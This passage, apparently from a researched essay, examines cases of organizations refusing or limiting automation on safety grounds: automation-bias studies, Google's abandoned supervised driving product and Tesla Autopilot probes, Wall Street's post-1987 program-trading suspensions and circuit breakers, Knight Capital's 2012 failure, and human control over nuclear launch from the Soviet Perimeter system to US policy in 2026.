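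Bainbridge suggested remedies such as a short period of hand control in each shift, not a return to manual work. A warning from American aviation in November 2026 closely fits Bainbridge's argument. Walsh (2026), in *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*, reports that a safety committee for private and other non-airline flying blames reliance on autopilots and declining hand-flying skills for some fatal crashes into terrain. Auto-GCAS prevents the same kind of accident, but without requiring the pilot to supervise anything.

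Budzyń and colleagues (2025) measured fading skill at four Polish medical centers that had introduced AI to spot growths during colonoscopy. In procedures done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centers introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomized, so other changes at the centers could explain part of the drop, but the doctors were experienced and the effect appeared within months.

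### Experiments on automation bias

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, tested 80 students on a simple flight simulator. Some had only gauges, which were always correct. The others also had a computer that pointed out events and recommended actions, and these students knew it was not perfectly reliable. When the computer failed to point out an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it on the same events. When the computer recommended something the gauges contradicted, students followed it in about 65% of cases.

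Expertise reduces the problem but does not remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main set wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
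| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Training people to use AI may not be enough either. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of training in using AI. All could consult ChatGPT's advice on six written cases, but for half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six answers. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others.

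These experiments include far more automation errors than a good product would make in use. That could make real supervisors look better than they are, because people who see frequent mistakes have reason to stay suspicious. But a doctor treating a real patient has more at stake than a volunteer with a written case.

Adding a person can help when the person is better at the task than the machine. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to outperform both where people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone where the AI was better. A safety case that relies on a human in the loop therefore needs evidence that the person can recognize that particular machine's errors. The Patriot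 crews who accepted a false missile track had the authority to stop a shot but little basis for doubting the display.

### Google's highway driver assistance

Google ran into this problem in 2012, when its self-driving car project, now Waymo, had software that could handle most highway driving. Google lent cars to employees outside the project for their commutes. The volunteers promised in writing to pay attention the whole time and knew that cameras were recording them.

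The volunteers liked the system and said they arrived home less tired. But Google's monthly report on the project for October 2015 describes one volunteer who turned to look in the back seat for a laptop to charge a phone while the car was traveling at 65 miles per hour. In 2017 Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, told reporters that the recordings also showed people putting on makeup and one who had fallen asleep. He said such drivers found it hard to take over because they had lost track of what was happening around them.

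Google stopped work on the product and concentrated on cars that would never need a driver to intervene. The software worked and the testers wanted it, and Google gave up the chance to be early in a market that others soon entered. How much it sacrificed commercially is harder to judge, because it did not make cars and would have needed a manufacturer as a partner, and because a driverless taxi service could eventually be worth more than a highway feature. But the recordings came before the decision and bear directly on the stated reason, so they are better evidence of a safety motive than most companies can offer.

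### What rivals sold, and what regulators found

Tesla released Autopilot in October 2015. It checked attention mainly by sensing force on the steering wheel, which detects a hand but not where the driver is looking. General Motors followed in 2017 with Super Cruise, which used a camera to watch the driver's face and worked only on highways the company had mapped. Ford's BlueCruise, introduced in 2021, took a similar approach. These companies accepted the supervision problem that Google had avoided and tried to manage it by monitoring drivers.

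The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) examined nearly 1,000 crashes involving Autopilot. Kahn and colleagues report its finding that foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes. The agency also concluded that Autopilot's design did not keep drivers sufficiently engaged. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update with more prominent alerts and a suspension for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. The update came with no training, and owners could leave some of its safety features off. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the update had worked.

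In October 2025 NHTSA opened another investigation, covering about 2.9 million Teslas, after reports that the company's more capable system, Full Self-Driving, had run red lights and driven into the wrong lane. That December, California's motor vehicle department adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's use of the name "Autopilot" was misleading. Tesla dropped the name from its marketing in the state, and in February 2026 the department announced that it would not suspend the company's license to sell cars.

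Camera monitoring of drivers has not resolved the safety concerns. NHTSA is also investigating BlueCruise after Fords hit stationary vehicles on highways at night in 2024, killing three people. That year, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, rated the safeguards of 14 partly automated systems. It rated 11 poor and only one acceptable.

None of this shows that supervised cars crash more often than ordinary ones. NHTSA's crash reports share the flaw Mapes found in the Air Force's analysis, because the agency lacks reliable figures on how many miles people drive with each system on. Tesla publishes miles per crash, but its drivers use Autopilot mostly on highways, where crashes are rarer anyway. Insurance data have shown no convincing safety benefit from partial automation, which is a weaker finding than showing that it causes harm.

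The evidence is better for the product Google chose to build instead. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities and found that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. The cars still make mistakes, and in December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because some had passed stopped school buses. But Waymo did not open a driverless service to the general public until 2020, eight years after Google's tests. If a supervised product would have been safer than ordinary driving during those years, people died because Google withheld it.

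### When refusal is safer: an illustration

Whether it would have been safer depends on how often the machine fails and how often the supervisor misses a failure. Suppose that an attentive person driving without automation has four accidents per million miles, and that each fault in the automation causes an accident unless the supervisor steps in. The accident rate with a supervisor is then the fault rate multiplied by the share of faults the supervisor misses. All the figures in the table are invented.

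| Stage of the technology | Automation alone (accidents per million miles) | Share of faults missed | Automation with supervisor | Attentive human alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 100 | 3% | 3 | 4 |
| Middle | 10 | 50% | 5 | 4 |
| Mature | 1 | 90% | 0.9 | 4 |

At the early stage, a supervisor sees a fault every 10,000 miles and has good reason to stay alert. At the middle stage, faults come every 100,000 miles, so many drivers go several years without seeing one. Accidents rise from three to five per million miles, even though the machine is ten times better, because the supervisor has stopped watching. The middle stage is the only one of the three at which refusing the supervised product is safer.

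More generally, supervised automation is safer than an attentive driver when the share of faults its supervisors miss is smaller than the driver's accident rate divided by the machine's fault rate. If supervisors missed 41% of faults, as the students with the computer did, the machine would have to make fewer than about 10 faults per million miles.

The answer also depends on which human the automation is compared with. Real drivers are sometimes drunk, tired or looking at a phone. If they average six accidents per million miles, the supervised car is safer even at the middle stage. An organization that compares automation with an ideal human will refuse it for too long.

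Supervisors can also cause accidents by overriding a machine that is right. Test pilots made this kind of override when they pushed against an Auto-GCAS recovery. If wrong interventions add 0.2 accidents per million miles at the mature stage, the supervised rate becomes 1.1, slightly higher than the rate for the machine alone.

Some mistakes about timing do more harm than others. On these figures, refusing the product at the middle stage prevents one accident per million miles, while refusing it at the mature stage causes about three. If annual mileage stayed the same, one year of refusing the mature product would cancel the benefit of about three years of justified refusal at the middle stage.

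To tell which stage it has reached, an organization needs to know what share of faults its own supervisors miss. Faults are rare in ordinary service, so measuring this takes a long time. The organization can measure it faster by planting faults, as the experimenters did. Airport security agencies already insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags and record how many the screeners catch.

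## Keeping a limit when rivals do not: program trading on Wall Street

When Google dropped its highway driving product, it left the market to Tesla and other carmakers. Wall Street firms faced a harder version of this problem after the stock market crash of October 1987. Under pressure from critics, many stopped using their own money for *index arbitrage*, a profitable kind of computerized trading. Each firm that stopped made the trade more profitable for those that continued. By May 1988 nearly all the big firms had stopped, but by September 1989 at least three had resumed.

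### How index arbitrage makes money

A stock index such as the S&P 500 tracks the price of a large group of shares. Traders in Chicago buy and sell *futures* on the index, which are contracts whose final value depends on the index's level on a set date. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which investigated the crash, explains that a futures contract normally costs slightly more than the shares. Its buyer can earn interest on the cash in the meantime but misses the dividends, so the normal price gap equals the interest minus the dividends.

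Suppose the index stands at 300, interest for three months is 1.5%, and three months of dividends are worth 0.75%. A three-month contract should then trade at 302.25. If heavy selling in Chicago pushes it down to 300.25, it is two points too cheap. A firm that owns the shares can sell $15 million of them in New York and buy 100 contracts in Chicago, each worth $500 per index point.

| Item | Amount |
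|---|---|
| Interest earned on the $15 million | +$225,000 |
| Dividends given up | −$112,500 |
| Extra cost of the futures (0.25 points) | −$12,500 |
| Profit before trading costs | $100,000 |

When the contracts expire, the firm buys its shares back. If the market has fallen, the firm loses on the futures but saves the same amount on the shares, so its profit does not depend on which way prices move.

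Such gaps close quickly, and the trade can involve hundreds of stocks, so firms used computers to spot the gaps and send the orders through the New York Stock Exchange's electronic system, DOT. *Program trading* means trading a whole basket of stocks at once, and index arbitrage is one form of it. Furbush, a former economist at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, writes in *Program Trading in Context* that index arbitrage made up about half of program trading. He adds that people on the trading floors still made the decisions, so the automation was mostly in finding the trades and sending the orders.

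### Portfolio insurance and the crash

*Portfolio insurance* was a way for pension funds and other large investors to limit their losses. A computer model calculated how much of a fund to keep in shares at each level of the market, and the amount shrank as prices fell. Most portfolio insurers sold futures, because that was faster and cheaper than selling the shares. Unlike an arbitrageur, who buys in one market while selling in the other, a portfolio insurer in a falling market only sold, and did so at almost any price.

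On Monday, October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 508 points, or 22.6%. Critics argued that portfolio insurance and index arbitrage had fed each other. Under this *cascade theory*, portfolio insurers sell futures, which become too cheap relative to the shares. Arbitrageurs buy the futures and sell shares in New York, which drives share prices down. The lower prices then trigger more sales under the insurers' models.

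The portfolio insurers had fallen behind their models. *10 Years After*, a review by the SEC officials Lindsey and Pecora, reports that the models called for at least $12 billion of sales by the end of the previous Friday, but that the insurers had sold less than $4 billion. Other traders expected the remaining sales and sold ahead of them.

### The dispute over causes

The task force, often called the Brady Commission after its chairman, concluded that portfolio insurers played a leading part in the crash, along with a few mutual funds that had to raise cash for departing customers. On October 19, three insurers sold just under $2 billion of stock and the equivalent of $2.8 billion in futures. The task force saw index arbitrage mainly as the way selling in Chicago spread to New York.

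The SEC's staff were more critical of program trading. In *Concerning the October Market Break*, the agency's chairman, Ruder (1988), told a Senate committee that index arbitrage and a closely related strategy had accounted for 37.6 million shares sold that day, portfolio insurance for at least 39.9 million and other programs for 11.8 million. Together these sales made up 14.7% of the exchange's volume. The staff concluded that such selling had made the crash faster and deeper, though it was not the sole cause.

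A staff study by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees the Chicago futures markets, rejected the cascade theory. The study, *Final Report on Stock Index Futures and Cash Market Activity During October* (1988), argues that much of the gap that Monday morning was an illusion, because many stocks had not yet opened and the index still included their Friday prices. Index arbitrage also shrank after 2 p.m., while the market kept falling. A week later the Dow fell another 157 points on a day when firms reported no index arbitrage.

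Each regulator's staff was more lenient toward the market it supervised, which is a reason for caution about both staffs' conclusions. Furbush's study for the SEC divided the day into five-minute intervals and found that prices did not systematically fall further when program selling was heavier. In the afternoon, when arbitrage had tapered off, the market fell twice as fast as before. The SEC did not release the study until May 1989, after months of negotiation over its wording.

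Furbush's test is better evidence than the volume figures, since heavy selling on a bad day does not prove that the selling caused the fall. The test is not decisive, because traders may also have stopped buying for fear of more program sales. Even so, the case against portfolio insurance was stronger than the case against index arbitrageurs, who at least bought futures when nobody else wanted them. Yet the public pledges that followed concerned index arbitrage. Many portfolio insurers had already cut back without a pledge; the CFTC found that they abandoned their plans, or sold less than the plans required, during October.

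### The exchange's curb

The New York Stock Exchange acted first. On October 20, the day after the crash, it barred its members from sending index arbitrage orders through DOT because it feared long delays for ordinary investors' orders. Lindsey and Pecora write that portfolio insurers were still selling futures in Chicago that morning, but arbitrageurs stopped buying them because they could no longer easily sell shares in New York. The futures price fell 27% between 10 a.m. and 12:15 p.m., and the huge gap between futures and share prices persuaded many investors that shares would fall further.

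The curb was a real refusal of automation because it took away a working system over fears that it would fail under the load. It protected the order system but probably made the panic in the futures market worse.

In January 1988 the exchange tried a milder version, asking firms not to use DOT for these trades on days when the Dow had moved 75 points or more. It later lowered the threshold to 50 points. The rule still allowed firms to send orders to the trading floor by hand, and they did, because the trades were profitable enough to be worth doing more slowly. After studying two volatile days in April, the staff of the SEC (1988) judged the curb "largely ineffective".

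### Customers push the firms to stop

Meanwhile, some large customers were taking their business away. Robert Kirby, who ran a $15 billion investment firm and had sat on the Brady Commission, cut dealings with Goldman Sachs, Merrill Lynch, Morgan Stanley and Salomon Brothers by 20% to 25%. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kirby Partially Boycotts 3 Brokerages*, Kirby objected to the volatility and to a conflict of interest, because a broker trading for itself could exploit what it knew about its customers' orders. Kirby could not cut deeper without getting worse trades for the firm's clients, which limited how much the boycott could hurt the brokerages.

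Later in January, Shearson Lehman Brothers and E. F. Hutton, which were merging, suspended program trading for their own accounts, citing the worries of clients and their own brokers. Shearson was one of the larger program traders but made little of its profit from it, and Hutton was a minor participant, so the decision cost them little. Salomon said it would continue and that its clients had not pressed it to stop.

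The Los Angeles Times' *Controversial Practice Halted by 2 Brokerages* also quotes traders who had noticed that the gaps between futures and shares were widening as program trading declined. Wider gaps meant more potential profit, so firms that stopped gave their rivals a greater incentive to continue. In the example above, if departures widened the gap from two points to three, the same trade would earn $150,000 instead of $100,000.

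Even so, the holdouts gave way on May 10, 1988, when Salomon, Morgan Stanley, Kidder Peabody, Paine Webber and Bear Stearns suspended index arbitrage for their own accounts. Merrill Lynch, Goldman Sachs, First Boston and Prudential-Bache had already announced that they would stop. The Los Angeles Times' *5 Brokerages Suspend Own Program Trades* reported that hardly any major firm was still doing such trades for itself.

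It is hard to say how much the five firms gave up. Salomon said the business made up less than 0.2% of its revenue, and Morgan Stanley said about 0.5% for the first quarter. But the analyst Perrin Long estimated that stopping could cut pretax profits at such firms by 10% to 20%, since their other earnings were weak. Both can be true, because a low-risk trade that needs few staff can make up a much larger share of a firm's profit than of its revenue.

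### The gap for clients

Four of the five firms went on doing the same trades for clients, mainly large pension funds. By then client business may have been more than half of all program trading. Only Bear Stearns stopped for clients as well. Its chairman, Alan Greenberg, thought index arbitrage was "good for everybody" but said it was a "subterfuge" for a firm to stop doing it for its own account while still doing it for customers.

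Greenberg had a point about crash risk, because selling $15 million of shares in a falling market has much the same effect on prices whether the shares belong to Morgan Stanley or to a pension fund. The firms' ban on own-account trading did more to address Kirby's other complaint, the conflict of interest, because a broker that never trades for itself cannot profit by trading ahead of its customers.

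Outsiders also had little published data to check. The New York Stock Exchange published no figures on program trading until August 1988, according to WatersTechnology's *NYSE Now Reports Program Trades Weekly*. Even after that, the totals in the press combined a firm's own trades with its clients'. Merrill Lynch, for example, ranked seventh in index arbitrage in September 1989, although it had stopped program trading for its own account after the 1987 crash.

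### Who came back

Paine Webber, Merrill Lynch and Goldman Sachs kept their bans for more than a year and still had them in October 1989. By then, Morgan Stanley, Kidder Peabody and Bear Stearns had gone back to program trading for their own accounts. The Los Angeles Times' *Wall Street Critics Call for Further Market Reform* (1989) lists Salomon among the big program traders that month, but it also lists Merrill, which still had its ban, so Salomon's trades may have been for clients.

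| Firm | What it had stopped by May 1988 | Index arbitrage, September 1989 (million shares) | What it stopped in October 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | Own trades | 53.1 | Own trades, again |
| Kidder Peabody | Own trades | 34.6 | Own trades, again |
| Bear Stearns | Own and client trades | About 19 | Own trades only |
| Merrill Lynch | Own trades | 12.8 | Client trades too |

The Los Angeles Times' *3 Major Brokerages to Curb Program Trading Activity* gives neither a date nor a reason for the three firms' return. They most likely returned because nothing kept them out. They had called their suspensions temporary, had set no conditions for ending them and had never accepted that the trading did harm. A firm that believes its restraint is pointless will probably drop it once the criticism fades, especially if the trading is profitable. By September 1989, the most active index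 arbitrageur was Morgan Stanley, one of the firms Long had expected to lose most by stopping.

The suspensions do not seem to have reduced program trading for long. It made up 12.6% of the exchange's average daily volume in December 1988 and 7.6% in April 1989, then reached a record 13.8% that September. Without public figures from before August 1988, nobody can tell how much higher the share would have been if the firms had continued.

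### The second round of suspensions

On October 13, 1989, the Dow fell 190 points, and anger at program trading returned. Kemper Financial Services, a large Chicago money manager, told Morgan Stanley, Bear Stearns, Kidder Peabody and the smaller Oppenheimer that it would stop using them as brokers while they did program trading for themselves. All but Kidder gave in within days, and Kemper resumed using them. Kidder gave in the next Monday. This time Bear Stearns kept program trading for its clients, as its rivals had done when Greenberg criticized them 17 months earlier.

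Two firms that had kept their earlier limits now went further. Paine Webber stopped all program trading, for clients as well as for itself. Merrill Lynch stopped index arbitrage for clients until it was "satisfied that effective controls are in place", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Merrill Lynch, Kidder Peabody Curb Program Trades*. This at least tied the limit to a condition, though the condition was vague and only Merrill would judge whether it had been met.

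Goldman Sachs announced that it would lobby the exchanges for tighter limits on program trading. A firm that has already stopped such trading for its own account has a commercial reason to want a rule, because it would deny rivals the profit the firm has given up. The request may still have been sincere, and only a rule could cover the firms that had returned to program trading.

Program traders expected to outlast the protests, as they had after 1987. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Program Traders Defend Practice*, James Carder, whose firm used index arbitrage, compared the criticism to a witch hunt and predicted that Congress would not ban the practice. Others warned that a ban in New York would be futile because investors would soon be able to make the same trades overseas.

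### Fear of a crash or fear of customers

Index arbitrage worked, the firms and their clients wanted it, and the firms gave up some profit by stopping. As an example of refusing automation on safety grounds, the case is weakest in the reasons the firms gave. Most of the five firms that suspended index arbitrage in May 1988 defended it at the same time. John Gutfreund, Salomon's chairman, said that stopping was "not the answer to volatility in the marketplace". The firms implied that they were responding to criticism and trying to head off regulation. Shearson came closer to a safety reason when it said that extreme volatility was eroding investors' confidence, though this was still a worry about losing customers.

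Some of the customers did fear another crash. Kemper's chief investment officer said that index arbitrage generally made prices swing more within the day, and Kemper was prepared to change brokers over it. The safety concern came from these customers rather than from the firms they were pressing, which helps explain why the limits came and went with public anger. A firm that stops to please its customers may resume once they stop watching, even if the risk of an accident remains.

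The customers were also divided. The pension funds whose orders sustained program trading were clients too, and a broker that refused them risked losing their business to another firm. A broker could satisfy both groups by program trading for clients but not for its own account.

### Collars and circuit breakers

While the firms made and dropped their pledges, the exchanges wrote rules that applied to everyone. In October 1988 the SEC approved *circuit breakers*, which stopped all stock trading for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points in a day and for two hours if it fell 400. A separate rule, the *sidecar*, held program orders sent through DOT for five minutes after S&P 500 futures fell 12 points, so that the exchange could match buyers with sellers.

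The sidecar was first used on October 13, 1989. Some traders again tried to get around it by hand, but the Los Angeles Times' *Program Trades Not a Big Factor* (1989) reports that they made little difference. Critics had a stronger objection to Chicago halting futures trading while New York kept trading shares. Investors who could no longer sell futures had more reason to sell shares. The Brady Commission had warned that the two were really one market, and a limit on only one could push the selling into the other.

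In 1990 the exchange adopted a stricter *collar*. Once the Dow had fallen 50 points, arbitrageurs could sell S&P 500 shares only at a price that had last moved up. After a 50-point rise, they could buy only at a price that had last moved down. The collar covered every index arbitrage order in those stocks, however it reached the floor, which closed the loophole that had defeated the earlier curb. That year Congress also gave the SEC power to restrict program trading in volatile periods.

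Limits set in points shrank in percentage terms as the market rose. In October 1988, the first threshold of 250 points was about 12% of the Dow. The exchanges raised it to 350 points in early 1997, but when the Dow reached that limit in October, it had fallen only 4.54%. The SEC's *Trading Analysis* notes that the Dow had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945, and found little sign that the market had needed a halt. The exchanges switched to percentages in 1998. Since 2013 the thresholds have been falls of 7%, 13% and 20% in the S&P 500, and they triggered four trading halts in March 2020.

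The 50-point collar became outdated in the same way, and by 1998 it was taking effect on most trading days. The exchange changed the collar's threshold to 2% of the Dow in 1999 and abolished the collar in 2007, judging that it meant less in modern markets. The circuit breakers have lasted much longer, probably because they rarely take effect and stop everyone at once when they do. No firm loses business to a rival during a halt, so firms have little reason to evade it.

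### Knight Capital and controls on automated orders

On May 6, 2010, in what became known as the flash crash, the Dow fell nearly 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within minutes. The exchanges introduced trading pauses for individual stocks, and that November the SEC adopted its market access rule. The rule requires a broker connected to an exchange to have automatic checks that block an order before it goes out if it looks like a mistake or would take the broker or a client past a preset financial limit. It covers the firm's own orders and also client orders, which the 1988 pledges left out.

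The failure at Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, showed why the checks were needed. On August 1, 2012, the New York Stock Exchange opened a new program for small investors' orders, and Knight had written software to take part from the first day. A technician had installed it on seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders but missed the eighth. That server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders switched it on. The function could no longer detect when an order was complete, so it kept sending more.

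Knight's staff did not know which software was at fault. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old function there as well. In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades and lost over $460 million.

The market access rule was already in force, but Knight had not properly complied with it. The firm had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not connected it to anything that could stop the orders. Its systems had also sent 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. Outside investors put in $400 million to keep Knight going, and it merged with a rival, Getco, the next year. In October 2013 the SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule.

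## Turning a refusal into a rule: nuclear launch and autonomous weapons

The circuit breakers outlasted the brokers' pledges partly because they applied to every firm at once and a regulator backed them. Nuclear-armed states have no regulator above them, so if a government promises never to let a machine launch nuclear weapons, a later government can withdraw the promise. American presidents kept the launch decision in human hands for decades without any such promise. Since 2022 the United States has made the promise in several forms, including a policy paper and a statute, and it appears to have already withdrawn one of them.

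### Why a state might automate retaliation

A nuclear state deters an attack by convincing its rivals that it could strike back. In the early 1980s, Soviet leaders feared losing that ability. A missile from the American Midwest would take about half an hour to arrive, but one from a submarine offshore might take ten minutes. Soviet planners expected the Pershing II missiles that the United States began deploying in West Germany in late 1983 to be at least as fast. Before the missiles landed, officers would have to judge whether the warning was real, reach the leadership and pass on its orders. A *decapitation strike*, which kills the leaders first, might leave thousands of warheads with nobody to order their use.

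Bunkers offer limited protection. The central command post of Russia's land-based missile force lies 30 meters underground in a small town near Moscow, according to a paper from the Institute for Security and Technology (2020). An enemy who knows the location can aim several warheads at it.

One response is to launch as soon as sensors report an attack. The United States kept that option, which makes the decision to launch depend on the sensors being right. The Soviet Union planned mainly to absorb a first strike and retaliate with whatever survived, although during the 1980s it was working toward being able to launch while an attack was under way. Waiting until after the strike made a false alarm less dangerous, but someone had to survive to give the order.

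### What Perimeter did by itself

The Soviet answer was Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand. Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* dates its entry into service to 1985. Former Soviet officers and designers have described a sequence of checks. In a crisis, a senior official would switch the system on, which gave advance permission to retaliate. Sensors then monitored for the ground shock, light and air pressure of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If the sensors detected an explosion, the system checked whether its links to the General Staff still worked. It was designed to wait if they did, on the assumption that somebody with authority was still alive. If the links had failed, the power to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.

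The officers had to decide whether to fire *command missiles*, rockets that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. These would broadcast launch codes from high above the country to the surviving nuclear missiles, which could take off even if their own crews were dead. The Soviet military tested this in November 1984, when a command missile in flight triggered the launch of an intercontinental missile elsewhere. Perimeter therefore automated the detection of an attack and the transmission of the order, but required a human decision between the two.

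It is uncertain how much those officers would really have decided. They would have been cut off from their superiors, with permission already granted and every indicator showing that their country was being destroyed. An officer in that position might have refused, but the military presumably chose and trained people who would follow the procedure.

### The evidence that Soviet leaders rejected full automation

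The journalist David Hoffman, who interviewed several participants for a 2009 book on the end of the arms race, reports that Soviet planners considered but rejected a version with no people in it. The missile designer Viktor Surikov told American researchers in the 1990s that Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, then chief of the General Staff, had turned down an automatic trigger.

Other participants disagree. The American analyst Bruce Blair revealed the first details of Perimeter in 1993, and more interviews with former Soviet officials became public in 2009. *The Dead Hand* (2009), an essay by Peter Smith, notes that some of those officials doubted the system was ever fully deployed, while others' accounts suggest it may have been fully automatic. No Soviet document open to researchers settles the question.

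Valery Yarynich is the best witness for the version with duty officers. He had served in the first Soviet intercontinental missile division, worked on nuclear communications and visited Perimeter's bunkers in the early 1980s. According to an obituary in West Hawaii Today (2012), he later had grave doubts about the systems he had helped build, and called it "utter stupidity" to keep Perimeter secret, because a hidden system could not deter anyone. Given this criticism, he was probably not trying to make the Soviet military look good. Still, he was recalling secret work years later, and people who build such a machine have an obvious reason to remember the human safeguard.

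Yarynich and another veteran, Zheleznyakov, also said the system reduced the pressure to launch early on an uncertain warning, because leaders would know that retaliation was certain even if they waited. *Perimeter, again* reprints their explanation from Wired magazine. It would also account for the secrecy that annoyed Yarynich, since only Soviet leaders had to know about Perimeter for it to have this effect. If the explanation is right, automating part of the retaliation process made it easier for leaders to wait for better evidence of an attack.

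Soviet planners probably considered full automation and rejected it, since Hoffman's and Surikov's accounts both suggest this. Their reason is less certain, because either fear of an accident or unwillingness to give up control would have led to the same choice.

### The false alarm of September 1983

On September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the command center for Oko, the Soviet Union's early-warning satellite system. The National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* notes that the Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner only three weeks earlier. The computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. The usual explanation is that the system had misidentified sunlight reflecting off high clouds as the flames of rocket engines.

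Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* gives Petrov's reasons for judging the alert false. He thought a real American attack would have used far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the satellites. Ground radar, which would have picked up real missiles minutes later, showed nothing.

There is little reason to doubt this account, though much of the detail comes from Petrov. The evidence for the popular claim that he prevented a nuclear war is much weaker. Petrov did not control any missiles. The computer passed such alarms up automatically, and there were at least three more command centers between his post and a decision to act. Since the Soviet Union planned to wait for nuclear explosions on its territory before retaliating, the alarm would probably have led at most to a preliminary order to prepare its forces. But Petrov could not be sure of that, and his report made a dangerous misjudgment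 less likely.

The episode is good evidence against connecting satellites directly to missiles. Oko's designers were proud that computers, not people, assessed the signals, but in this case the computers misread them. Petrov caught the error by thinking about how the United States would fight, which the software could not do.

The satellite false alarm is less relevant to Perimeter, which was not yet in service and would not have reacted to satellite warnings alone. Perimeter also needed physical signs of explosions and a loss of contact, neither of which clouds can produce. These signals came from unrelated equipment, unlike the reports from the two Patriot batteries that shared a fault in 2003. But in a war, both signals might have appeared without a nuclear attack on Moscow. Conventional bombing could have cut the lines to the General Staff, and a Soviet warhead could have exploded by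 accident.

Nobody could have measured that risk by testing. Suppose a fully automatic launcher had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false launch each year, which adds up to about a 4% chance of at least one over 40 years. To show with 95% confidence that the annual risk was no higher than 1 in 1,000, its owner would need about 3,000 years of operation without a false launch. A government deciding whether to automate nuclear launch therefore has to rely on argument, whereas EASA can ask manufacturers for more flight data before it allows one pilot in cruise.

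### How the United States wrote its refusal down

In its October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The promise covers the analysis a president sees as well as the order itself. Britain and France made a similar pledge the same year.

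In 2023 Senator Ed Markey and three House members, one of them a Republican, sought a firmer rule. Their bill, which did not pass, would have banned federal spending on a nuclear launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control. A spending ban can be effective because officials who violate it break the law.

In October 2024, a framework issued alongside President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 prohibited agencies from using AI to remove the human from decisions about using nuclear weapons. On November 16, Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Lima and affirmed the need for human control over those decisions. Their statement was politically notable because China usually avoids such commitments, but it was only one sentence and included no means of verification.

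In December, Congress included section 1638 in the annual defense act. The section makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decisions. Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* calls this the country's first policy on AI in nuclear command and credits it with ensuring human control. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, overstates both points, because the 2022 review came first and the law states a policy without attaching a penalty. The section's formal title, as listed in the AGORA database of AI laws under *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, begins "Sense of Congress".

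Three months later, *Modernizing Arms Control* (Guerra, 2025) still urged Congress to put human oversight of nuclear launch into law, but argued that this would not be enough without other measures to reduce the risk between the United States and China.

The position became less clear on June 5, 2026, when the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance", which appears to include the October 2024 prohibition. The new memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons, but it ordered a classified annex, so a replacement may exist that the public cannot read.

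Nothing in the memorandum suggests that President Trump wants to automate nuclear launch. The privacy group EPIC attacks the change as a loss of protection in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Michael Horowitz, who oversaw autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon under Biden, sees more continuity than change in his article with Nguyen, *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. But the prohibition had lasted only 19 months, and one general sentence removed it.

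Five days later, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Republican majority accepted this language, which came largely from a Democratic bill. By mid-October the full House had passed its own version of the bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026), but Congress had not yet agreed on a final text.

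| Commitment | Who could enforce it | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | The president, through the Pentagon | Any later president |
| Framework prohibition, October 2024 | The president, through the agencies | Any later president; apparently reversed in June 2026 |
| Biden-Xi statement, November 2024 | Nobody | Either government |
| Section 1638, December 2024 | Congress, through hearings and budgets | Congress, by a new law |
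| Senate committee's ban, 2026 | Congress, and possibly the courts, if it becomes law | Congress, by a new law |

Even a statute would depend partly on the president's cooperation, because presidents have long claimed wide powers as commander in chief and most details of nuclear command are secret. But with a statute in place, a president who wanted to automate launch would have to defy Congress or persuade it to change the law, and either would be harder than issuing a memorandum.

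### What Directive 3000.09 requires

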